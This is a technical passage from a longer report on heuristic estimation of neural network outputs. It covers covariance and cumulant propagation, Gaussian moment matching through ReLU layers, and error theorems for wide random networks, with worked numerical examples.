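The problem gets worse in longer chains. Suppose m variables each have variance 1, each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9, and the variables are added with alternating signs. Treating all the other covariances as zero gives the sum a variance of m − 1.8(m − 1), which is −2.2 for five variables and −78.2 for a hundred. Filling in the missing covariances by multiplying along the chain gives about +1 for five variables.

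Tracking every covariance prevents this kind of failure, but missing higher-order cumulants cause the same problem and take much more computation to supply. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth-order cumulant of 100, and third- and fifth-order cumulants of zero. If the sixth-order cumulant is also assumed to be zero, the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is −9,085, which is impossible for a square. (The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 instead of 103 for the average of X⁴.) Maximum entropy doesn't help here, because no distribution with these first five cumulants has the highest entropy. A nearly Gaussian variable can reach the required fourth-order cumulant by taking a huge value extremely rarely, and the rarer the value, the closer the entropy gets to a Gaussian's and the larger the sixth-order cumulant becomes.

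A theorem by Józef Marcinkiewicz helps explain these failures. It implies that a variable with any non-zero cumulant above order two has infinitely many of them. So if an estimator keeps a non-zero third- or fourth-order cumulant but sets all cumulants beyond some order to zero, no distribution has the resulting cumulants.

Christiano and colleagues reject the fix of rounding negative estimates up to zero, because it amounts to assuming that the uncomputed terms exactly cancel the computed ones, and because a simple version of it breaks linearity. They also reject ignoring the covariances that led to the negative estimate, because any single covariance is evidence about the answer, and a rule for discarding such evidence might discard nearly all of it.

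### Deduction and projection

Gabriel Wu describes a general type of method called a deduction–projection estimator, of which covariance propagation is one example. It alternates between deduction steps, which carry out part of the computation exactly, and projection steps, which replace the result with something simpler so that the next deduction stays feasible. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact, but the intermediate results would usually be far too complicated to write down.

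An estimator of this type applies to a computation made of several functions in a row, such as the layers of a network. Building one requires a manageable family of distributions, a measure of how close two distributions are, and a way to find the member of the family closest to a given distribution. The estimator starts with the input distribution, works out what the first function does to it, and replaces the result with the closest member of the family. It repeats this for each remaining function, and its estimate is the mean of the last distribution.

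In covariance propagation the family is the Gaussians, and the closest Gaussian is the one with the same means and covariances. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the information lost by using one distribution in place of another. Assumed density filtering, an established statistical method, uses the same kind of projection. It updates a Gaussian belief on each new measurement, then replaces the result with another Gaussian. Covariance propagation has no measurements, so only the computation changes the distribution.

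Wu notes that cumulant propagation beyond order two fits this description less well, because it isn't a projection onto a simpler set of distributions. Wu also warns that these estimators often have no provable bound on their error.

### Adding up the errors

Although nobody can usually bound the final error, there is an exact formula for how it arises. Suppose that an estimator makes n simplifications, one after each step. Let h₀ be the true answer, and let hᵢ be the answer from making the first i simplifications and then doing everything afterwards exactly. The estimate is hₙ, so

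estimate − truth = (h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (hₙ − hₙ₋₁).

The i-th bracket compares two calculations that differ only in whether the estimator makes simplification i. The final error is the sum, over all steps, of how much each simplification changes the final answer. This follows from algebra alone, but we usually can't calculate the brackets, because that would require doing the later steps exactly, which takes too much computation.

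For the ten copied bits, the estimator first treats one copy as independent of the other nine. If those nine stay perfectly correlated with each other, this lowers the answer from 1/2 to 1/4. The next simplification lowers it to 1/8. The changes in the answer are −1/4, −1/8, −1/16 and so on down to −1/1024, and they add up to the whole error, −511/1024. They are all negative because each step ignores a positive correlation.

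On this circuit, covariance propagation is exactly right at every step. This is partly luck, because the third-order cumulant of a fair bit is zero. With a bit that is 1 a tenth of the time, covariance propagation is right for two copies but estimates 0.028 instead of 0.1 for three.

A simplification may not cause a visible error straight away. On the circuit with p, q and r, covariance propagation replaces the true joint distribution of p and z₂ with a Gaussian. The estimates for p and q are still exactly right, but the replacement lowers the answer for r from 3 to 1. The error can take much longer to appear. A circuit could carry the earlier coin flips X, Y and Z = XY, where every pair looks independent, unchanged through a hundred steps before multiplying all three together. Covariance propagation would get every mean and covariance right until the multiplication began, and would then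 estimate the product as 0 when it is actually 1.

A correlation therefore matters only if some later step uses it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* deals with computations that multiply many random factors together. The bracket for a simplification is then the average value of the change it made to the product so far times all the remaining factors. A large change causes no error if this average is zero, and a small one can cause a large error if the remaining factors are large where the change occurred. ARC uses this fact to decide what to keep.

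If a calculation has 20 steps and each introduces an error of 0.01, the total error depends on how those errors combine.

| How the errors combine | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 0.20 |
| Uncorrelated with each other | about 0.045 |
| Same direction, each step multiplies earlier error by 1.5 | about 66 |
| Same direction, each step halves earlier error | about 0.02 |

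Uncorrelated errors partly cancel, so their typical total is 0.01 × √20. If each step multiplies the error carried into it by 1.5, the total is 0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹⁹). A third of that total comes from the first step's error, which has grown from 0.01 to about 22.

Repeated squaring shows this kind of growth in a real circuit. Let x be a random sign again, so that x², x⁴, x⁸ and x¹⁶ all equal 1. Covariance propagation gets the mean of x² right but gives it a variance of 2, as if x were Gaussian, although the true variance is 0. Its estimates for the means of the four powers are 1, 3, 25 and 1,713.

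Errors can also fade along a chain of estimates. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls moving without friction on a pool table, all starting in the left half. Tracking every collision is hopeless, but an estimate can treat the balls as independent, which makes each almost equally likely to be in either half after 20 seconds. Errors about the early collisions then have little effect, because almost any arrangement of the balls would have spread out by that time.

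Knowing that each step is accurate to 0.01 therefore doesn't tell us much about the accuracy of the final answer. Later steps may magnify the error, and checking means and covariances won't detect a discarded third-order cumulant. We also have good reason to expect errors in the same direction, because an estimator usually makes the same simplification at every step. Relying on the errors to cancel means assuming independence again, this time between the errors. In random networks, we can at least measure how the error grows with depth.

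*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a heuristic estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates would tend to be too low, it should already have raised them. The paper also considers a weaker requirement, that the errors average zero over some family of problems, but for two estimation problems it found obstacles to building an estimator that meets even this. Errors that average zero could still be large on individual circuits.

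### When more information makes an estimate worse

The correct value for x¹⁶ is 1. Mean propagation gives 0 and covariance propagation gives 1,713, so covariance propagation is far less accurate even though it tracks more. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation is worse than no estimate at all.

They don't expect even an ideal estimator to get closer to the truth with every valid argument. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known, so the estimate for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

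This is harmless bad luck unless somebody is choosing the arguments. The sum of a million unrelated signs, each +1 or −1, is typically about 1,000 in size, but someone who pointed out only the positive ones could push the estimate up to about 500,000 without making a false statement. A debate between two opposing sides doesn't always fix this. If a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, the true average is 0, but each turn by one side adds 2 and each turn by the other subtracts only 1. Someone could also bias an estimate from sparse covariance propagation by choosing the list of pairs to make a network look safe. Christiano and colleagues think the worst forms of this problem affect only badly behaved quantities, but they say that finding it everywhere would call their whole project into question.

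### Worst-case circuits

Deciding whether any input makes an arbitrary boolean circuit return 1 is the satisfiability problem, which has no known fast general algorithm. So a fast estimator can't be expected to have a small percentage error on every circuit. Christiano and colleagues had hoped for an estimator that would at least avoid provably impossible answers.

This was difficult even for circuits that only add up multiples of their inputs. Suppose there are m inputs, m intermediate values and m outputs, and we want to estimate the variance of every output. The exact calculation takes about m³ steps with the ordinary method, and somewhat fewer with the best known matrix algorithms. ARC wanted a reasonable estimate in about m² steps, which for m = 10,000 would be 10,000 times faster than the ordinary method. Sparse covariance propagation is that fast, but it can give negative variances.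 There is a good way to fill in the missing covariances when the known ones form a simple chain, but ARC knew of none that worked for every pattern.

In 2023 ARC announced a contest, in *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, for solving two closely related questions about filling in missing matrix entries. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, nobody solved either problem completely, and ARC gave three partial prizes of $500. ARC had wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of the precision, but now guessed that growth as a power of the precision was the best possible. Angell (2024) later presented solutions of this slower type in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*.

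Eric Neyman of ARC proved a more general limit. Unless P = PP, no fast estimator can have the other properties ARC wants and also guarantee a non-negative estimate whenever it is given a proof that a quantity f(x) is never negative. P = PP would mean that a fast algorithm could always tell whether more than half of a circuit's inputs make it return 1, which hardly any computer scientist believes. The theorem concerns a guarantee for all circuits, so it doesn't rule out accurate estimates for random networks or for particular trained ones.

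ARC responded by weakening the requirement, so that its estimator would have to give a non-negative answer for a particular x only when someone supplied a proof for that x. In the matrix problem, the filled-in covariances may therefore imply a negative variance for some combination of variables that nobody has examined yet. Once someone supplies the proof for that combination, the estimator has to change the covariances.

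## Treating each layer of a network as Gaussian

The rules for sums and products don't cover a ReLU, because its average output depends on the whole distribution of its input. The usual solution is to treat that input as Gaussian. Researchers outside ARC have used this assumption since the 1990s, often to work out how uncertainty about a network's input, such as noise in a camera image, affects its output.

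### The mean and variance of a ReLU

Suppose the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. We can write it as μ + σu, where u is a standard Gaussian. The ReLU returns this value if u is above −μ/σ, and 0 otherwise. The mean output is therefore μ times the probability that the input is positive, plus σ times the average of u, counting u as zero whenever the input is negative. Let φ be the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ the probability of falling below that point. The probability of a positive input is Φ(μ/σ), and the average of u works out to φ(μ/σ), so the mean M and variance V of the output are

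M = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

V = (μ² + σ²)·Φ(μ/σ) + μσ·φ(μ/σ) − M².

For a standard Gaussian input, M = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and V = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. If μ is −2 and σ is still 1, the mean output M falls to 0.0085, all of it from the 2.3 per cent of inputs above zero.

Both formulas are exact if the input is Gaussian. When the network's own inputs are Gaussian, this is true at the first hidden layer, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. Errors can therefore begin only at the second layer of ReLUs.

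### Why a layer's inputs are closer to Gaussian than its outputs

The output of a ReLU is far from Gaussian. When the input is a standard Gaussian, the output's skewness (a measure of asymmetry) is about 1.64, compared with 0 for any Gaussian.

But the next layer computes weighted sums of many such outputs before it applies its own ReLUs. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term, as long as no small group of terms dominates. For example, the sum of 100 independent ReLU outputs has a skewness of only 0.16. Mixing positive and negative weights usually reduces the skewness further, since the terms are then skewed in opposite directions. Versions of the theorem also cover weakly dependent terms, which is the relevant case here because all the neurons in a layer respond to the same input.

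Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, call this a loose justification and say that a theory of when the Gaussian approximation applies is an open problem. The argument fails if a few weights are much larger than the rest, or if the activations of many neurons rise and fall together because the neurons detect the same feature, and training could produce either condition.

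### From variances to covariances

The formulas for M and V appear in Frey and Hinton (1999), *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*. Their networks ran in the opposite direction from the ones in this report. Random hidden neurons generated an image, and the task was to infer the hidden values from the image. Frey and Hinton approximated the distribution of the hidden values by treating the neurons as independent, each with its own mean and variance. They knew this was inaccurate, but their training method maximised a lower bound on the log-probability of the data that holds however poor the approximation is. There is no comparable guarantee when the same formulas are used to predict a network's output.

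Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, applied the formulas to image networks whose pixels carry Gaussian noise. At each layer they keep a mean mᵢ and a variance vᵢ for every neuron. A weighted sum with weights wᵢ then has

mean = the sum of wᵢ·mᵢ (plus any constant), variance = the sum of wᵢ²·vᵢ.

The rule for the mean is exact, but the rule for the variance ignores all covariances between neurons. Ignoring them means the method needs only two numbers per neuron and a single pass through the network. Gast and Roth report that the resulting uncertainties correlated well with the networks' errors. This is useful for flagging doubtful predictions, but it doesn't show that the variances are the right size, because variances that were all ten times too small would correlate just as well.

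A leaky ReLU returns cx instead of 0 when x is negative, for some small c, so it equals ReLU(x) − c·ReLU(−x). Gast and Roth's variance formula for the leaky ReLU correctly includes the covariance between these two terms. If the terms were separate neurons, their method would ignore that covariance, because it assumes that neurons are independent.

Assuming that neurons in a layer are independent can underestimate an output's variance by an arbitrarily large factor. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, give the example of m neurons that all copy one standard Gaussian input, followed by an output that averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but assuming independence gives 1/m. The Gaussian assumption is exactly right here, so the error comes entirely from assuming independence, as it does with the ten copied bits in a circuit.

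Avoiding it requires the covariance between every pair of neurons. The difficult part is the covariance of ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) when x and y are correlated Gaussians. Wright and colleagues derived a series for it:

Cov(ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) = the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of (ρᵏ/k!)·Aₖ·Bₖ.

Here ρ is the correlation between x and y, Aₖ is σᵏ times the k-th derivative of M with respect to μ for the neuron x, and Bₖ is the same quantity for y. The first term is the covariance of x and y, multiplied by the probability that x is positive and by the probability that y is positive. The later terms correct for the bend in the ReLU.

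In practice one has to cut the series off. Wright and colleagues measured the resulting error for inputs with variance 1, correlation 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for an approximation that Anqi Wu and others published in 2019. The series converges more slowly when the correlation is strong. For x = z and y = −z, with z a standard Gaussian, the true output covariance is −0.159. One term gives −0.25, two give −0.170 and four give −0.164.

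Wu and colleagues note that the correlation between two different neurons in a random network of width n is typically only about 1/√n, so a few terms of the series are enough. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so their algorithm computes the variances exactly and uses the shortened series only for pairs of different neurons.

Kuang and Lin replaced the series with closed formulas for ReLU and four other activation functions. When x and y have mean 0 and variance 1, a case others had already solved, the formula for ReLU reduces to

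E[ReLU(x)·ReLU(y)] = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ·(π/2 + arcsin ρ)) / 2π.

For ρ = −1 this is 0, as it should be, and subtracting the product of the means gives the covariance of −0.159 again.

They also extended the method to residual networks, in which a layer adds its input, or a weighted version of it, to the output of its activation function. Estimating the variance of this sum requires the covariance between a ReLU's output and the values that bypass it. The covariance of ReLU(x) with y is the covariance of x with y times the probability that x is positive. For instance, z and ReLU(z) have covariance 1/2, so the variance of z + ReLU(z) is 1 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.341, whereas ignoring the covariance would give 1.341.

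These formulas give the exact means and variances for any network with one hidden layer and any Gaussian input. For deeper networks, the Gaussian assumption is the only approximation, apart from small numerical errors.

### Tests on trained networks

Wright and colleagues tested their method on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The network had four convolutional layers (which apply the same small set of weights all over the image) followed by two ordinary layers, and it output a score for each of the ten digits. In each of 200 trials, they added Gaussian noise with randomly chosen covariances to a test image, then compared the estimated mean and variance of every score with the results from 75,000 samples.

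For each digit, the average ratio of the sampled mean to the estimated mean was between 0.999 and 1.001. For the variances, the average ratio was between 1.001 and 1.009. An earlier method, which approximates the network itself with a simpler one, had variance ratios between 1.38 and 1.73.

These results are very good, and no worse than Wright and colleagues' results on random networks, where the average variance ratios were between 1.007 and 1.016. The small errors don't look like chance, because all fourteen average variance ratios, for trained and random networks together, are above 1, which means the estimated variance was slightly too low every time. This is what one would expect from an estimator that makes the same simplification at every layer.

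However, the test covered only noise around one image at a time, not the variation between different images, which is much less like a Gaussian. It also checked only means and variances, so it doesn't show how well the method would estimate the probability of an unusually high score.

Kuang and Lin ran a broader set of tests on smaller problems. They built 36 networks with three inputs and one output, using either 5 hidden layers of 400 neurons or 20 layers of 100. The networks covered five activation functions, with and without residual connections. They tested each network on Gaussian inputs with variances of 0.01, 1 and 100, for a total of 108 cases. They estimated the true mean and variance of the output from twenty runs of 65,536 evenly spread sample points. They scored each method by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its Gaussian and the Gaussian with the true mean and variance.

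They compared their method with linearisation, which replaces the network with its straight-line approximation at the mean input, and with two versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network on a few chosen inputs. At the largest input variance, the median ratio of the other method's divergence to that of their method was about 340 for linearisation, and 33 and 2,000 for the two unscented transforms.

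Those ratios reflect the competitors' errors more than the accuracy of the Gaussian assumption. An input variance of 100 takes a network far outside the region where a straight line fits it. Kuang and Lin illustrate this with a network that computes sin(x), for which linearisation gives an output variance of 100 when the true value is about 0.5. Only 16 of the 36 networks were trained, each on just ten random data points. The medians pool trained and untrained networks, so they can't show whether training makes the Gaussian assumption less accurate.

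Kuang and Lin also prove that their method is accurate when the input varies little. If the standard deviation of the input halves, the error falls by a factor of about 16, compared with about 4 for linearisation. The proof requires an activation function with four bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU because of its corner. It also covers only the error in averages of smooth functions of the output, not the error in the probability that the output crosses a sharp threshold.

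Kuang and Lin's method took 88 milliseconds on one of the wide networks, while running 65,536 samples took 1.79 seconds. In 88 milliseconds, a sampler could have run about 3,200 samples, with a typical error of 1.8 per cent of the output's standard deviation. The method's error would have to be no larger than that to satisfy ARC's matching sampling principle on that network. Estimating a mean by ordinary sampling doesn't take exponentially more computation as the number of inputs grows, although Kuang and Lin say that Monte Carlo does.

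Both groups also tried their methods on Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Wright and colleagues trained small ones on nine data sets and scored them by how much probability they gave to unseen data. The more accurate covariances gave a better average score than the cruder 2019 approximation on five data sets, the same score on three and a worse score on one. Every difference was smaller than the spread between random splits of the data. On two data sets, training by sampling scored better than both methods.

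Kuang and Lin explain that such scores are a poor test of the approximation because training can adjust the weights to compensate for errors in the formulas. A network can therefore predict well even if the distributions passed through it are wrong. They instead trained Bayesian networks by sampling, then compared the formulas with a million random draws. On the two data sets they highlight, adding terms to Wright and colleagues' series made it more accurate, and the exact formulas were more accurate still. Some error remained even with one hidden layer, because a random weight times a random activation isn't Gaussian.

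None of this work applies to today's large language models. Kuang and Lin did not test their method on large networks, and their formulas don't apply to softmax, a function that large language models use in their attention layers.

### Two neurons and a threshold

The smallest network in which the Gaussian assumption can fail has two layers of ReLUs. In one example, the first layer is the earlier pair of neurons, a = ReLU(z) and b = ReLU(−z), where z is a standard Gaussian, and the output is ReLU(a + b − 2).

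Since either a or b is always zero, a + b = |z|. The output is positive only when |z| is above 2, which happens for 4.6 per cent of inputs. Positive and negative values of z each contribute 0.0085 to the mean output, so the true mean is 0.0170.

An estimator like Gast and Roth's starts with each hidden neuron's mean of 0.399 and variance of 0.341. It assumes that a and b are independent, so a + b has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682. After subtracting 2, the input to the last ReLU has mean −1.202 and standard deviation 0.826. Treating this input as Gaussian and applying the formula for M gives 0.0267, which is 57 per cent too high.

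The obvious fix is to include the covariance of a and b, which is −0.159. This lowers the variance of a + b to its true value, 0.682 − 2 × 0.159 ≈ 0.363, and the standard deviation to 0.603. The formula now gives 0.0052, which is 69 per cent too low. This is slightly further from the truth than the previous estimate, even though the estimator now has the correct mean and variance.

The errors from the two assumptions had partly offset each other. With the right variance, treating |z| as Gaussian lowers the answer by 0.0118. Ignoring the covariance then raises it by 0.0215, which gives the original error of +0.0097. Correcting the covariance removed the larger error and left the −0.0118 from the Gaussian assumption.

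How much this matters depends on the number that the last neuron subtracts.

| Amount subtracted | True mean output | Independent and Gaussian | Correct variance, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.238 | 0.153 |
| 2 | 0.0170 | 0.0267 | 0.0052 |
| 3 | 0.00076 | 0.00097 | 0.00002 |

The repair cuts the error from 43 to 8 per cent when the neuron subtracts 1. But when the neuron subtracts 3, the repaired estimate is about one-fortieth of the true value, while the unrepaired one is 27 per cent too high.

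The Gaussian assumption is weakest in the tails, the rare values far from the mean. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as |z| is roughly right about typical values, even though 9 per cent of its values are negative. But its tail shrinks much faster than that of |z|, which shrinks at the same rate as the tail of z. Subtracting a larger number makes the output depend on a more distant part of the tail. The estimate that assumes independence stays more accurate only because its variance is too high, which happens to put more probability in the tail.

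A Gaussian can also assign too much probability to extreme values. Kuang and Lin constructed an example in which their own method fails for this reason. A hidden neuron is always either 0 or 2, with equal chance. The output is some weight α if the neuron is above 3, and 0 otherwise, so the output is always 0. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, both 1, exceeds 3 with probability 2.3 per cent. For α = 1,000, the method therefore estimates a mean output of 23. Fitting a Gaussian to a language model's outputs to estimate how often rare ones occur can lead to the same error.

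Repairing only the Gaussian assumption doesn't help for the two-neuron network either. If a and b kept their exact individual distributions but were independent, the mean output would be about 0.057, more than three times the true value. An accurate estimate needs both repairs. With the correct variance of |z|, the estimate is 0.0052, and a standard correction for skewness, based on a third-order cumulant, raises it to 0.0161, within about 5 per cent of the true value.

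## Wide random networks, and correcting the Gaussian approximation

Adding a single third-order cumulant corrected the two-neuron estimate. But a layer of 256 neurons has almost 17 million third-order cumulants, and far more of order four, so an estimator needs a rule for which ones to omit. Wu and colleagues derived one for wide networks with random weights, in which cumulants shrink at a known rate as their order rises. Covariance propagation then becomes an early stage in a series of corrections, and for some networks they can prove how accurate each stage is on average.

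### One network, not an average over networks

The networks have n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps the activations at a similar scale from layer to layer. The inputs are standard Gaussians, as before.

The estimator works with one fixed draw of the random weights. Most theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. Physicists call an average for one fixed draw "quenched" and an average over all draws "annealed". In this problem the annealed average is 0, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be positive as negative. This is a bad estimate for any particular network. In a very wide network with one hidden layer, the true average of an output is typically about 0.8 away from zero, and an estimate of 0 is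 about as accurate as averaging two random runs.

Wu and colleagues average over the weights only when they score their method. They compare the estimate with the truth for each network separately, then average the squared errors.

### How width makes cumulants small

The input to neuron i is zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, where the xⱼ are the activations of the previous layer. We assume for now that these activations are independent. Each weight has a random sign and a size of about 1/√n, so we can find the sizes of the cumulants by counting terms.

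The variance of zᵢ is the sum of Wᵢⱼ²·Var(xⱼ). Its n terms are positive and about 1/n in size, so the sum stays near 1 however wide the layer is. The covariance of zᵢ and zₖ is the sum of Wᵢⱼ·Wₖⱼ·Var(xⱼ). These terms are also about 1/n in size, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel and the sum is only about √n × 1/n = 1/√n. The third-order cumulant of zᵢ is a sum of n terms of size about n^(−3/2), also with random signs, so it is about 1/n. The terms of the fourth-order cumulant contain Wᵢⱼ⁴, which is never negative, so they don't cancel. There are n of them, each about 1/n², so this cumulant is also about 1/n.

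A cumulant of order r has a typical size of at most about n^(−(r−1)/2), unless every neuron in it appears an even number of times, in which case it can be √n times larger. Ignoring constant factors, the sizes are as follows.

| Cumulant of the inputs to a layer | Typical size | Size at n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or variance of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/√n | 0.06 |
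| Third order | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, neurons in pairs | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, otherwise | n^(−3/2) | 0.0002 |

The n³ third-order cumulants of one layer together contribute only about 1/n to each third-order cumulant of the next layer, because each is multiplied by three small weights with random signs.

The activations in a real network are not independent after the first layer. Wu and colleagues prove that the cumulants have the same sizes without assuming independence, for polynomial activation functions. They multiply cumulants that share neurons and sum the products over all the neurons, as in the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs. They show that every such total grows at most in proportion to n, first for the input and then for each layer in turn. Since there are n² pairs of neurons, a squared covariance is at most about 1/n on average. There are n³ groups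 of three, so a squared third-order cumulant is at most about 1/n² on average.

### From one layer to the next

The algorithm first chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. Each entry of the network's input has variance 1, and all other cumulants of the input are 0. The algorithm updates the cumulants at each matrix multiplication and activation function, then returns the means of the outputs.

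The matrix step is exact for the cumulants it receives. For example, the third-order cumulants become

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) = the sum over all a, b and c of Wᵢₐ·Wⱼᵦ·Wₖ꜀·κ(xₐ, xᵦ, x꜀),

with b written as β in the subscripts. Multiplying in one matrix at a time takes about n⁴ operations for order three, and about n^(r+1) for order r.

The activation function is harder, and the algorithm handles it with a Hermite expansion. The first few Hermite polynomials are 1, u, u² − 1 and u³ − 3u. If u is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages zero. Because of this, cutting the expansion off after degree k leaves the best approximation by a polynomial of that degree, measured by mean squared error. For ReLU the expansion begins

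ReLU(u) = 0.399 + 0.5·u + 0.199·(u² − 1) − 0.017·(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) + …

The first two terms sum to the line 0.40 + 0.5x that approximated ReLU earlier, with a mean squared error of 0.091. Adding the quadratic term lowers the error to 0.011, and the fourth-degree term lowers it to 0.005.

Each neuron has its own expansion because each has its own estimated mean and variance. A neuron's k-th Hermite coefficient, cₖ, is the average of the activation function's k-th derivative over a Gaussian with that mean and variance. So c₀ is the mean output M from the earlier formula, and for ReLU, c₁ is the probability that the input is positive. The k-th term of Wright and colleagues' series for the covariance of two neurons' outputs, xᵢ and xⱼ, is (1/k!)·cₖ(i)·cₖ(j)·Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)ᵏ.

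Suppose both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 1/16, a typical size at width 256. The first term of the series is 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003. Keeping only the first gives an error of about 2 per cent, and this percentage shrinks as the network gets wider. Kuang and Lin's exact formulas would remove the error, but Wu and colleagues find that in a wide random network this would barely change the accuracy of the final answer.

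Pairing a neuron with itself gives its variance, and the covariance in the series is then 1 instead of 1/16. The first term alone gives 0.25, which is 27 per cent below the true variance of 0.341. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error, because a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink.

The covariance series holds only for Gaussian inputs. Wu and colleagues generalise it to inputs with any cumulants, and to output cumulants of any order. Each term of their formula multiplies some Hermite coefficients by some cumulants of the inputs, and they draw a diagram for each term to show which neurons its cumulants connect. For the mean output of a single neuron, the formula begins

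M + (c₃/6)·κ₃ + (c₄/24)·κ₄ + …,

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third- and fourth-order cumulants of its input. There are no separate terms for the mean and variance because the coefficients already account for them. The skewness correction in the two-neuron network was the κ₃ term of this formula. There, κ₃ was 0.218 and c₃ was 0.300, so the correction was 0.0109.

The algorithm uses the sizes in the table to choose which terms to compute, leaving out those whose square is typically of order 1/n^K or smaller. With K = 2, it keeps only the first term of the covariance series and treats the inputs to each layer as Gaussian. With K = 3, it adds both corrections to the mean, since κ₃ and κ₄ are about 1/n.

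Wu and colleagues credit an earlier paper, by Fischer and others in 2022, with explaining how to combine cumulants with Hermite expansions in neural networks. That paper's experiments and error analysis concentrated on means and covariances.

### Two repairs

The algorithm as described so far has a large error, because cutting off the series fails whenever the same neuron appears twice. The first repair is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For the variance of a neuron with a Gaussian input, this gives the earlier formula for V, which is exact. A third-order cumulant in which neuron i appears twice becomes

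κ(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ) = Cov(xᵢ², xⱼ) − 2·E[xᵢ]·Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Both covariances on the right-hand side are between different neurons, so a short series is accurate again. Wu and colleagues call the cumulants of such powers over different neurons "power cumulants".

The second repair applies when K is odd. With K = 3, some fourth-order cumulants are as large as the third-order ones, but tracking all n⁴ of them would take too long. Because random weights favour no direction over any other, the large fourth-order cumulants in the next layer depend mainly on the sum of κ(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ, xⱼ) over all i and j. The algorithm tracks this sum, called the full trace, instead of the individual fourth-order cumulants. With K = 1, the full trace is the sum of the neurons' variances, and the algorithm gives each neuron in the next layer a variance equal to the average of the old variances times the sum of its own squared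 weights.

To check that the repairs matter, Wu and colleagues removed both and measured the error on networks with four hidden layers at a range of widths. Without the repairs, the mean squared error should in theory stop shrinking as width grows, and it did. The reason is clear in the simplest cases. With K = 2, where only the first repair applies, the algorithm without it estimates the variance in the example above as 0.25 instead of 0.341, regardless of width. With K = 1, where only the second repair makes a difference, the algorithm without it takes the variance of every neuron's input to be 1, whatever the true value.

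With both repairs, the measured mean squared error closely follows 1/n^K once the network is wide enough. Doubling the width n therefore halves the error for K = 1 and cuts it by a factor of 16 for K = 4.

### What the theorems cover

The basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1) operations, mostly because it multiplies the weights into the full table of order-K cumulants. For K of three or more, a factorised version avoids building this table. With K = 3, it stores three matrices, and each third-order cumulant is a sum of products of their entries. It multiplies the weights into each matrix separately, which takes about n³ operations instead of n⁴ and gives exactly the same estimate. However, the matrices gain 6n columns at every layer, so the total number of operations grows with the square of the depth.

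Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about these algorithms. Both require polynomial activation functions and hold the depth fixed while the width n grows. The target is a mean squared error of order ε² for each output, averaged over random weights. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. The algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is at most ε².

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. The first theorem is that the basic algorithm reaches the target in time of the same order. The second is that, if ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorised version needs only about n/ε² operations, which makes it n times faster than sampling. At width 256, 1/n² is about 1/65,000, so the guaranteed gain applies to estimates that would need roughly 65,000 or more sampling runs. The gain can exceed n because K must be a whole number.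 For example, if ε² is exactly 1/n³, sampling takes about n⁵ operations and the factorised algorithm about n³.

These theorems replace several heuristic assumptions with proved statements about random networks. The proof bounds the errors from setting the cumulants above order K to zero, cutting off the expansion and keeping only the full trace, and it tracks those errors through the later layers. The key difference from the circuits of Christiano and colleagues is that the weights are drawn independently. The proof uses this independence to derive the sizes of the dependencies between activations rather than assuming them.

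The proof also bounds the average of every higher power of the error, as well as its square. This limits how often the method can fail badly on an individual network. The fraction of networks whose error exceeds the typical size by a factor of, say, n^0.1 falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n. Wu and colleagues give the full proof for a simpler algorithm that avoids Hermite expansions, and what they call a detailed sketch of the changes needed for the algorithm they use.

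For ReLU the same approximations remain heuristic. Its Hermite expansion has infinitely many terms, and Wu and colleagues don't expect the complete sum of diagrams to converge at any fixed width. They expect the sum cut off at a fixed point to become accurate as the width grows, as is common in statistics, but they haven't proved it. ReLU's higher Hermite coefficients also grow without limit as a neuron's variance approaches zero, so a proof would need to show that very small variances are rare enough.

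Even for polynomials, the theorems leave the constant factors unspecified, so they guarantee nothing at a particular width such as 256. They also don't apply to trained weights, which can make specific higher-order cumulants much larger than random weights would.

### Tests at width 256

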